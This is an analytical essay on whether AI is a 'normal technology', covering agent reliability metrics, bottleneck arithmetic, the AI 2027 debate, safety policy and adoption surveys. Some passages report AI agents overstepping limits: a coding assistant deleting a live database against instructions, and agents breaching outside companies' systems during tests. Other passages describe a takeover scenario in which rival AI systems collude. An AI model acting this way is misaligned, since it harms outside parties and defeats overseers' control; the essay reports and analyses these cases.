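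Longer projects are harder to turn into benchmarks. In April 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's team introduced CRUX, a project that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks. In May, members of the team examined the claim that Google's AI agents had built an operating system for $916, and stressed the importance of independent evaluation.

One impressive project can show that an agent can do something, but not how often it succeeds. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of completing a large project. A company that tries 20 such projects has a 64% chance of at least one success, which it can then publicise. An outsider would need to know about the other 19 attempts, and how much people helped the agent, before drawing conclusions about ordinary use.

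### Two agents with the same accuracy

The same problem affects benchmark averages. In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan gave the example of an agent with 70% accuracy, which might solve the same 70% of tasks every time or have a 70% chance of solving any task. An employer could give the first kind of agent the tasks it can do and keep the rest for people, but the second kind might fail at any task.

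If each of the 100 tasks is run five times, the steady agent solves the same 70 every time. The erratic agent has a 70% chance of solving any given task on each run, so it solves only about 17 tasks on all five runs (0.7⁵ ≈ 17%). Both agents average 70%, and none of the agent benchmarks that Narayanan and his colleagues examined distinguished between them.

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, therefore tried to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where engineers want to know how a system fails as well as how often. As an example of an AI failure, they cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database in 2025 despite instructions not to.

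Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an assistant to browse the web and work with files. In τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, an agent handles customers' requests. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

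### How the study measures reliability

Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. Each agent attempted each task five times. If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, then:

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds or always fails at a task scores 1 for that task, and an agent that succeeds half the time scores 0. The steady agent in Narayanan's example scores 1 overall. The erratic agent, which has a 70% chance of success on each task, would score 0.16 over a very large number of attempts. Rabanser and colleagues also measured whether an agent took similar actions each time, whether it took them in the same order, and how much its costs varied.

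Robustness is how well performance holds up when conditions change. The researchers made some tools return errors, changed the format of data and reworded instructions without altering their meaning. They divided accuracy under each change by normal accuracy and capped the score at 1. If an agent's accuracy falls from 70% to 63% when the instructions are reworded, its robustness to rewording is 0.9.

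Predictability concerns whether an agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for instance, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it claims 80% confidence. But an agent with 70% accuracy that claims 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated without giving any hint about which results to check. The study therefore also measured discrimination, or how often the agent was more confident about a success than about a failure. A third measure, the Brier score, takes both qualities into account:

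predictability = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The agent that always claims 70% confidence scores 0.79.

Operational safety is how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do. On τ-bench, the rules include checking a customer's identity and charging the correct amount. A language model looked for violations and rated each as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score is:

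safety = 1 − (share of tasks with violations × average severity of those violations)

An agent that breaks rules on 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, gets a high safety score of 0.98, even though a few of the violations could be disastrous. Rabanser and colleagues therefore left safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

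### What improved and what did not

Narayanan said in his keynote that accuracy rose sharply over the 24 months of model releases, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The paper calls these reliability gains small. They were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, perhaps because τ-bench's customer service tasks are more structured than GAIA's open-ended ones.

Consistency was the weakest area. Agents usually took similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and they often failed at tasks they had solved before. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' behaviour varies more because they have more ways to approach a task.

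The agents handled technical faults and format changes well. Rewording the instructions caused more trouble, although the newest models coped modestly better. This sensitivity is some of the study's best evidence for the narrow reading. Someone who understands a request to cancel a subscription should also understand a request to end a plan. An agent that can handle only one of these requests may be relying on familiar wording.

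Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent models got worse. An agent's stated confidence may therefore be about right on average without showing which answers a person should check. Recent models also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench, and severe violations were rare.

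Faulty tests can distort these measures too. When an agent solves a task but the answer key is wrong, its justified confidence looks like overconfidence. After the researchers removed the faulty tasks from τ-bench, predictability improved for nearly all the agents, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

### Problems with the metrics

Rabanser and colleagues intend their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the formulas still partly depend on it. An agent that fails every task has an outcome consistency of 1. A better model that solves each of those tasks half the time scores 0, and a still better model that always solves them scores 1 again. When models go from never solving hard tasks to sometimes solving them, their reliability can therefore appear to decline even though they have become more useful.

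Predictability has the opposite bias. Suppose an agent reports its average accuracy as its confidence on every task, so its confidence doesn't distinguish the tasks it failed from those it completed. If its accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its predictability score rises from 0.75 to 0.91. Since predictability makes up a third of the overall score, this alone would add about five percentage points to reliability, as much as the low end of the gain Narayanan reported.

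Five attempts per task are also too few to measure consistency precisely, and they make inconsistent agents look more consistent than they are. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five attempts it would score 0.2 on average, because chance produces runs of successes and failures. The erratic agent with 70% accuracy would score about 0.33 instead of 0.16. The conference version of the paper corrects a separate mistake in the consistency calculation, which readers had found.

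Because these biases skew the overall score in different directions, it is a poor measure of how far reliability lags behind accuracy. A ten-point gain in reliability also isn't equivalent to a ten-point gain in accuracy, since the two percentages don't share a unit. The separate results are more informative, and the evidence that agents often fail at tasks they can do does not depend on the overall score.

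Coding provides similar evidence. TestingCatalog's *Scale Labs debuts new Refactoring Leaderboard* reports Scale Labs' finding that models are two to three times as likely to solve a task at least once in three attempts as to solve it all three times. These two chances would be equal for the steady agent, but 97% and 34% for the erratic agent, a ratio of 2.8. Real agents are probably a mixture of the two, always solving some tasks while their results on others depend partly on luck.

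Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge further limits. They used only two benchmarks and one harness for each, and a language model judged safety. For models that allowed it, they also turned off the deliberate randomness in word choice, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The newest models in the study were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, so its results don't show whether Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra is more dependable.

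### Narrowness or a closing lag

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that better models will become reliable anyway. A model that solved every task every time would be consistent, and complete confidence in its answers would be justified. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but reply that current models are far from perfect and researchers keep creating harder tests. Two models with the same accuracy can also differ greatly in how safely a company can use them. That is a good reason to measure reliability now, but it doesn't show that the lag is permanent.

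The lag seems to be closing for calibration and rule-following but shows little sign of closing for consistency. The gap between METR's 50% and 80% time horizons also suggests that dependable performance comes later than occasional success. The trend on harder tasks could still change quickly, as it did on RLI between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5.

Low consistency is not strong evidence that a system's abilities are narrow. A pocket calculator is narrow but almost perfectly reliable, while an agent that completes three out of five attempts at a wide range of tasks has broad but unreliable abilities. Failures after a change of wording are more relevant to whether abilities are general or narrow, because they can show that an ability depends on familiar cues. The newest models have improved at handling such changes.

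Unreliability matters more for the question of speed. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably can be useful as an assistant, since a person can review its work, but unacceptable when it acts alone. Narayanan argues that for now an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes situations, and running without human supervision. He expects agents that collaborate with people to remain more successful than those that replace them. He also notes that variation in an agent's output can help when it collaborates with people, since someone looking for ideas doesn't want the same ones every time.

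An unreliable agent can produce reliable results when its work is easy to check. If an agent has a 70% chance of success and its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of producing at least one correct result in three attempts. When software can identify the correct result, as with a formal proof, the agent's inconsistency only makes the work more expensive. A competent person still has to judge a floor plan or an insurance report, and RLI's automatic grader accepted more than twice as many projects as people did. Unreliable agents will save less labour on this kind of work than their accuracy suggests, because someone still has to check every result.

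## The normal technology argument and its historical model

The time people spend checking an agent's work is one of many delays between AI gaining an ability and that ability having wider effects. Narayanan and Kapoor base their forecast on such delays. In their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. They predict that transformative effects will take decades, and they call this their median outcome without attaching probabilities to it.

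"AI as Normal Technology" argues that every stage between a new method and its widespread use has a speed limit, and that better models can't remove the strictest limits, which come from organisations and laws. Almost everyone accepts that these delays exist. The main disagreement is about whether sufficiently capable AI could remove them itself.

### Four stages and their speed limits

Theories of how technologies spread often separate invention, innovation and diffusion. For electricity, invention meant discovering how electromagnetism works, innovation meant building appliances, and diffusion meant their gradual spread. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion in two: early adoption, in which individuals learn to use a product, and adaptation, in which organisations and laws change around it. Narayanan's slides about the Knight First Amendment Institute paper give examples from software:

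| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Reliability and the last steps to a usable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning time and safety |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

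Benchmarks measure only the first stage, so even a perfect score is no direct measure of economic impact.

Research on methods can slow down when everyone pursues the same ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the field neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have a harder time catching on in fields that publish more papers. The blogger Scott Alexander and others from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Their reply accepts that conformity could become a problem but points out that AI research is still moving very fast. Recent gains in mathematics and coding support the reply. Narayanan and Kapoor can concede the point because they say their argument holds however fast methods improve.

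Products take longer to develop when they have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed people within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar feedback loop, in which better software let them drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by the AI Futures Project, say this took over two decades because safety limited how far developers could expand each round.

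People then need time to learn what a product is good for. Almost a year after the release of ChatGPT's reasoning models, fewer than 1% of people on ChatGPT used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's guide in AI as Normal Technology.

Adaptation is the slowest stage because many people have to change together. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious to everyone. In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan said this stage takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering. He speculated that if agents can one day write ten million lines of sound code, each team might have its own software instead of buying what everyone else uses. Much of the software industry would then move inside its customers' companies.

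### Uses where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in adopting AI where an error could seriously harm someone. In earlier work they listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques with a few hand-picked inputs. The more complex a model is, the harder it is to anticipate every situation it will encounter. For example, the health-records company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Regulators slow adoption further, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with medical devices.

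The AI Futures Project argues that this evidence reflects the 2010s and is now out of date. Hospitals needed meetings, money and training to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Alexander and his colleagues cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and they argue that the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Such figures depend heavily on the question asked and the doctors sampled.

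Both sides have a point, because consulting AI is different from letting it decide. A doctor who asks a chatbot to look for mistakes in a treatment plan remains responsible for the patient, and can benefit even if the chatbot is often wrong. A system that chooses treatments by itself has to be dependable before it takes on that role. The evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that people will be slow to delegate important decisions to AI, but it doesn't support a forecast that people will be slow to use AI when making those decisions themselves.

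### How factories adopted electricity

The main precedent for slow adaptation is the electrification of factories. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to help explain why computers had done so little for productivity. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines, so the machines had to stand near the shafts.

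At first, many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. The machines stayed where they were and the workers did the same jobs, so the factories gained little. The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and run an assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently, and governments had to write new labour laws. In his keynote in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan puts the whole process at 40 years. According to David, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

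One case can show that a transformative technology may take decades to produce large benefits, but it can't show that all of them must. AI also avoids some of the costs of electrification, since using a chatbot doesn't require rebuilding a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that instant access to new products has probably sped up diffusion slightly.

Narayanan concludes from this history that AI agents won't be drop-in replacements for workers, just as electric motors weren't drop-in replacements for steam engines. Whether the comparison holds depends on why the simple swap failed. Engineers had designed the old factory around a central engine, so replacing the engine with a motor kept all the old constraints. Companies have designed offices around people, so an AI system with all of a worker's abilities could take that worker's place without any redesign, and the savings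 could come at once. If the system can write expert reports but can't remember last week's meeting, the employer would have to rearrange the work around its gaps. The precedent therefore suits today's AI, with its uneven abilities, much better than it would suit AI that matched people at everything.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

A short formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, shows how speeding up one part of a job affects the whole. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest doesn't change, then:

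overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that the team understands and can answer for. Narayanan estimates in his keynote that writing and debugging code was about a third of the work before AI. If that third becomes ten times as fast, a project takes 70% as long as it used to (2/3 + 1/30), so the whole job is 1.43 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the whole job would be only 1.5 times as fast.

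The result depends heavily on coding's share of the work. A 2019 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite put that share at 9% to 61%, depending on the study. At 9%, instant coding would make the whole job 1.1 times as fast, and at 61%, 2.6 times as fast. They also cite a study of 100,000 developers, in which AI agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. With f at one third and s at eight, the formula predicts a 41% increase. This roughly matches the study's 30%, though writing eight times as many lines isn't the same as coding eight times as fast.

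The formula assumes that the rest of the job stays the same, which it may not. If checking the agent's code makes the other two thirds take 20% longer, tenfold faster coding makes the whole job only 1.2 times as fast. If AI instead doubles the speed of the other two thirds, the whole job becomes 2.7 times as fast. Narayanan and Kapoor report that engineers find supervising agents surprisingly time-consuming. In one set of volunteers' projects, only 44% of agent-written code ended up in the developers' saved work.

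They also argue that AI won't reduce the work of making decisions. Once AI can make a certain decision, a company's competitors can delegate it too, so it no longer gives anyone an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions. This is plausible, but it assumes that people will keep making the harder decisions better than AI can. Their argument about accountability doesn't depend on that assumption. They say societies can use law and shared norms to keep people responsible for what they deliver even if the technical barriers disappear. This kind of bottleneck could remain however capable AI becomes, but only as long as people choose to keep it.

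Doing work faster doesn't necessarily reduce the number of jobs. If each software project takes 70% of the time it used to, the number of engineers stays the same as long as demand for software grows by 43%. Narayanan and Kapoor think cheaper software could increase demand at least enough to keep engineers employed, since nearly all office work benefits from software.

The same arithmetic applies outside software. Narayanan said in his keynote that clinical trials of a new treatment often take 10 to 15 years. If discovering a drug took five years and testing it took ten, instant discovery would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast.

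### Why Narayanan says AGI is already here

Narayanan also said in the keynote, as published in AI as Normal Technology, that he agrees AGI has arrived in the economic sense of the term. He thinks existing models already have the potential to transform the economy, but that people will need a couple of decades to remove the barriers to using them.

This follows from his argument, though it sounds like a reversal. He lists several barriers outside the model: regulation, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, and the unwritten knowledge of professions such as medicine and law. If these are what hold back change, a better model will not speed it up very much. By the same logic, today's models would eventually have a large effect even if they never improved, because people would keep removing the barriers. He treats humanlike AI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement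 as separate goals, and says that reaching any one would not imply reaching the others. He thinks humanlike AI is still a very long way off.

The claim is hard to test because models keep improving, so nobody can observe what the models of 2026 would have achieved without later improvements. It is also in tension with another barrier on his list, reliability. He says that developers won't solve these problems in the lab, but his own team found that newer models judged their confidence better and broke fewer rules, so a company waiting for a more dependable agent is partly waiting for a better model.

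### The causal account in *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario, published two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, begins inside AI companies, where most of the delays don't apply. The companies use their own systems to do AI research, which produces better systems that do the research faster. They know the tools well and don't need a regulator's permission to use them internally. In the scenario, this leads to AGI in 2027 and could end in an AI takeover by 2030.

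The AI Futures Project says the adopters who matter most in this scenario are the AI companies, the government and the military. Hospitals and law firms could adopt AI slowly throughout without changing the outcome. In the worst ending, the United States and China each rely on AI to defend against the other, but the two systems make a deal with each other. In a better ending, humanity survives partly because a mediocre system of controls provides extra time.

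Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over research tasks gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement begins. Alexander and his colleagues reply that their own forecast contains no sudden jump either. Exponential growth is continuous but can still become very fast. Both accounts therefore describe gradual change, but they differ over how fast progress will become and whether anything outside the AI companies will slow it.

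Narayanan and Kapoor leave a gap in their case by excluding military use, which they say involves classified capabilities and needs separate study. Alexander's group objects that armed forces are central to any arms race and depend on the same companies as everyone else. A government that fears falling behind a rival may accept risks that a hospital would not.

### Whether AI could remove its own barriers

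Alexander and his colleagues also dispute the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and some are passable after 10 or 20 hours. The AI Futures Project concludes that self-driving cars took decades because their software learned inefficiently from data, and it sees no reason why future AI should have the same problem.

The comparison favors teenagers, who arrive at their first lesson with years of experience in seeing, moving and guessing what other people will do. In Chollet's terms, they have strong priors. But a language model also brings broad training to a new task. If future models could learn a job from a few examples, as people often do, that would undercut much of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that products take a long time to develop.

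Faster learning would not shorten safety testing, though. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95% confidence, that its cars have a serious accident on fewer than one trip in a million. It needs about three million trips without a serious accident, however quickly the software learned to drive. Testing causes this delay only where people demand proof of safety before use, and Alexander's group doubts that they always will. The group cites the social network X, which released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok. The chatbot began calling itself "MechaHitler", and X briefly took it down. After it came back, millions of people went on asking it factual questions.

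They also expect very capable AI to help directly with adoption. They say general AI is easy to fit into existing work because people can consult it as a lawyer consults a paralegal. Superintelligent systems could also help their developers persuade officials to cut red tape, and help with the harder job of building robots and refitting factories.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the external barriers would remain however good the AI became. Clinical trials are a useful test of both positions. A persuasive AI might convince a regulator to accept shorter trials, and a better-designed drug might fail less often. But if doctors want to know whether a drug is safe after five years, someone has to wait five years, unless doctors come to trust a prediction instead. Alexander's argument is stronger against barriers that consist of paperwork, habit or lack of skill than against delays that come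 from waiting for events to unfold.

### What the two sides agree on

Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who studies the security of AI systems, brought Narayanan and Kapoor together with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. The idea came from a workshop in July 2025, where Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none. The group's joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, appeared in Asterisk in November 2025.

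The statement focuses on what the five call strong AGI, meaning systems that learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides expect AI to behave broadly like a normal technology before strong AGI exists. When AI automates one task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another, and the remaining human tasks will limit the overall pace. They also agree that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it within the next decade.

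Narayanan and Kapoor still disagree with *AI 2027* about how strong AGI could come about. They think nobody can build it purely in a lab, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will produce it. In November 2025, three of its co-authors had these median dates for strong AGI: 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland). These dates were two to four years later than their April ones.

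All five thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They disagreed about how far high scores would translate into practical usefulness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The other three, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, accept that benchmarks overstate practical usefulness, but by less than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

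This agreement makes the larger dispute harder to settle soon. Both sides thought the world would probably look much the same in early 2029 as in 2025, so a few uneventful years would count only slightly against either. If strong AGI arrived before then, that would be much stronger evidence, because it would directly contradict Narayanan and Kapoor.

### Whether evidence could refute the thesis

Critics have asked whether any evidence could count against the normal technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor call it "a very weak claim" in their guide in AI as Normal Technology, and say many readers find it almost tautological. They decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who expect superintelligence. The AI Futures Project says it could not get them to commit to a timeline. It guesses that they have 50 to 100 years in mind, roughly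 the time between industrialisation and electrification.

One problem is the word "normal". *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan seems to foresee chief executives leaving most of their big decisions to AI, which would be hard to call normal. Narayanan has since drawn a clearer line, saying in his keynote that a future in which AI owned and ran companies would already be dystopian, even if the AI was aligned. *AI is not normal technology* objects instead that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from gradual effects to continuity with earlier technologies. This objection is logically sound, since an unprecedented change can also arrive gradually.

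The normal technology argument's description, prediction and prescription need to be assessed separately. The description, that technology affects society in stages as people use it, fits almost any future and so is nearly unfalsifiable. It is useful mainly as a reminder that a lab breakthrough does not immediately affect the economy. The prescription is advice, so it can be good or bad but not true or false.

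The prediction can be proved wrong. Narayanan said in 2026 that people would fundamentally reorganise work over a couple of decades, a much shorter period than Alexander's group had guessed. The joint statement in Asterisk goes further, saying that if strong AGI is developed and deployed within a decade, the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". This concession matters because the guide had said that human choices could lead to many different futures, including one like *AI 2027*. From that wording alone, Narayanan and Kapoor could have explained even a very fast transformation as a failure to control the technology.

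Relevant evidence could arrive before 2035. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI completes software projects of several weeks by itself, or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept both as signs of rapid progress in methods and still expect slow economic effects. A fairer test of their view would be how quickly companies adapt. The comparison with electricity would fail if companies in many industries, including regulated ones, reorganised their work around AI and became far more productive within a few years, even without strong AGI.

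### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety depend on a largely separate argument, and they accept that a reader can consistently agree with one argument and not the other. In their guide, they claim that people can control AI without solving alignment, the problem of training AI systems to act in line with people's values and expectations. They write that controlling AI this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

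Narayanan and Kapoor model the control of AI on ordinary computer security. Organisations can audit a system before they use it, monitor it while it runs and give it access only to what it needs. Other defences are outside the AI system. A program that writes emails can't detect whether a message is part of a fraud, so the best defences against fraudulent email are spam filters, safer browsers and user training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They compare a future software engineer to a crane operator, who leaves the heavy lifting to the machine but decides where the load goes.

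Alexander and his colleagues consider such controls valuable while AI is near or below human level, but expect them to fail against much more capable systems. They compare the problem to espionage. An intelligence agency needs good computer security, but it also has to make sure its own officers aren't working for the enemy, because no security procedure can fully contain a skilled and determined insider. This objection is persuasive if AI becomes far more capable than the people who supervise it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly reply that AI won't become that capable, because they regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

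The joint statement narrows the disagreement. All five authors consider alignment unsolved and want more research on it. They say people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and should not give current systems autonomous control over critical infrastructure such as data centres or nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore arguing that alignment isn't necessary for control, not that current models already behave well.

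### Resilience instead of restriction

People can also misuse AI deliberately, and slow adoption offers little protection against that. Narayanan and Kapoor concede this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought the risks might justify barring companies from releasing dangerous models. They acknowledge that an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The main question is whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

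They reject attempts to keep powerful AI out of most people's hands. Governments could restrict nuclear weapons because these need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no such bottleneck, and they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best private ones. Enforcing a ban would take ever wider powers over what companies release and researchers publish. They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

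Their alternative is to improve society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm. Security researchers already use automated tools as a standard part of defence, finding software flaws on a scale no person could match. To guard against biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, since an attacker needs much more than information.

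A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, takes them to mean that new laws against catastrophic AI risks would be premature. Their later position is more moderate. In the joint statement, they support requiring developers of the most advanced AI to disclose their safety measures, along with independent audits and stronger whistleblower protection.

The case against a permanent ban is strong, but relying on resilience has a weakness that Narayanan and Kapoor admit. Resilience takes money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, and they describe the US federal government as poor at this kind of work. They also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to face real danger during the transition. Even a delay of a few months could help if defenders used it to repair their systems. They accept this reasoning for modest measures, such as testing models before release.

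### Agents that exceeded their authorisation

Events in the summer of 2026 challenged the claim that control is fairly easy. In July, OpenAI's agents were supposed to be taking a test of their cybersecurity skills but broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

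A month before the Hugging Face attack, Narayanan and Kapoor described accidents with poorly supervised coding agents as exceptions that made the news because they were rare. That may still be true of ordinary companies. But OpenAI and Anthropic know their own models better than any customer does, and if they can't reliably contain an agent in a test, control is harder than the guide suggested.

The incidents also conflict with a premise of the wider thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, which leaves time to prepare. But these agents attacked outsiders during testing, and the long delay before most companies adopt a new model gives no protection against that.

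Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that alignment had failed here too. The companies had trained the models to behave well, and stronger isolation and closer monitoring might have stopped the attacks without any scientific breakthrough. People could also still intervene, as OpenAI did when it later paused some of its training. But controls meant to work without alignment must contain a model that does not stay within its limits, and in these cases they failed to do so.

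## Adoption, productivity and jobs so far

The normal technology view is consistent with people trying AI quickly, as long as organisations take decades to rearrange their work around it. Testing this requires more than one kind of data, because user counts are weak evidence of productivity and payroll records rarely identify who uses AI.

### How many firms use AI

The best record for American firms is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. It goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and each business answers once every twelve weeks. In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6% of firms with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in mid-November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. At that pace, about 8 percentage points a year, half of these firms would be using AI in about three years,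 though adoption of new technologies often speeds up after the early stages.

Older figures from the survey aren't comparable with newer ones. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", which also covers office work such as marketing and bookkeeping. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the effect on firms with at least 250 employees. About 12% of them reported using AI in September 2025 and about 30% by February 2026, an increase due mostly to the new question.

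The old series had also made AI use at large companies seem to be falling, as in a chart that the investment firm Apollo Global Management published in September 2025. Under the new question, the share of large firms using AI has climbed steadily, to 40.7% in October 2026.

The Bureau changed its wording again on 19 October 2026, after an executive order. It now asks firms about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explains that this used to be called AI. The first two surveys with the new wording gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change seems to have made little difference.

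*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Those firms accounted for 32% of employment, though many of their employees may never have used AI themselves.

So far, firms have predicted their own AI adoption fairly well. At the beginning of 2025, around 9% planned to use AI within six months, and a Federal Reserve (2026) note found that this matched actual use at the end of June. A year later, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months, and Kent Applied's table lists 21.7% for late June 2026.

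### Why the surveys disagree

Other surveys give much higher figures. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure of about 18% of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which about 41% of individuals reported using generative AI for work. Both can be right, because employees often use chatbots on their own initiative, and whoever fills in the firm's survey may not know about this use or may not think it counts.

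*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms actively used AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. A business would count even if it paid for only one employee's subscription. The figure appears to come from Ramp, which handles other firms' cards and bills, so it describes Ramp's customers and not a random sample of businesses.

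The highest figure comes from a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners who had completed the bank's training programme. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026), 86% of them used AI in August 2026, up from 56% in 2024. Owners who sign up for business training are probably keener than other owners to try new tools. A Census survey of households, which USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) describes, asked the looser question of whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months.

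| Figures from | Who answered or paid | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied | US firms with employees | Any business function, last two weeks | 24.6% (October 2026) |
| Allen | Individuals in the US | Generative AI for work | 41% (November 2025) |
| FRED Blog | US businesses, apparently Ramp customers | Paying for an AI product or service | More than half (September 2026) |
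| USAFacts | US adults | Anyone in the household, past two months | 57% (June 2025) |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% (published 2026) |
| The Tribune | Alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme | The business uses AI | 86% (August 2026) |

The Census figure is the best guide to the typical American firm because its sample is large and nationally representative. Its definition of AI use is also fairly strict, since a firm that last used AI a month ago doesn't count as a user. None of the figures in the table measures how much anyone uses AI, which matters more for productivity than whether they use it.

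### Access, hours and reorganised work

The claim that AI is the fastest-spreading technology in history is usually based on the number of users. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* that electricity took over 30 years to reach farm households after it reached cities, and that personal computers took 20 years to spread from early buyers to most American homes. The internet took about five years to reach the adoption rate that AI reached in two. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, less than three years after its release.

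The comparison is accurate but makes AI's spread look more impressive than it was. A farm had to wait for someone to build a power line, and a family had to save up for a computer. Someone who already has electricity, a computer and the internet can open a chatbot in a minute, often for free. Appel and colleagues themselves list existing digital infrastructure among the reasons AI spread so quickly.

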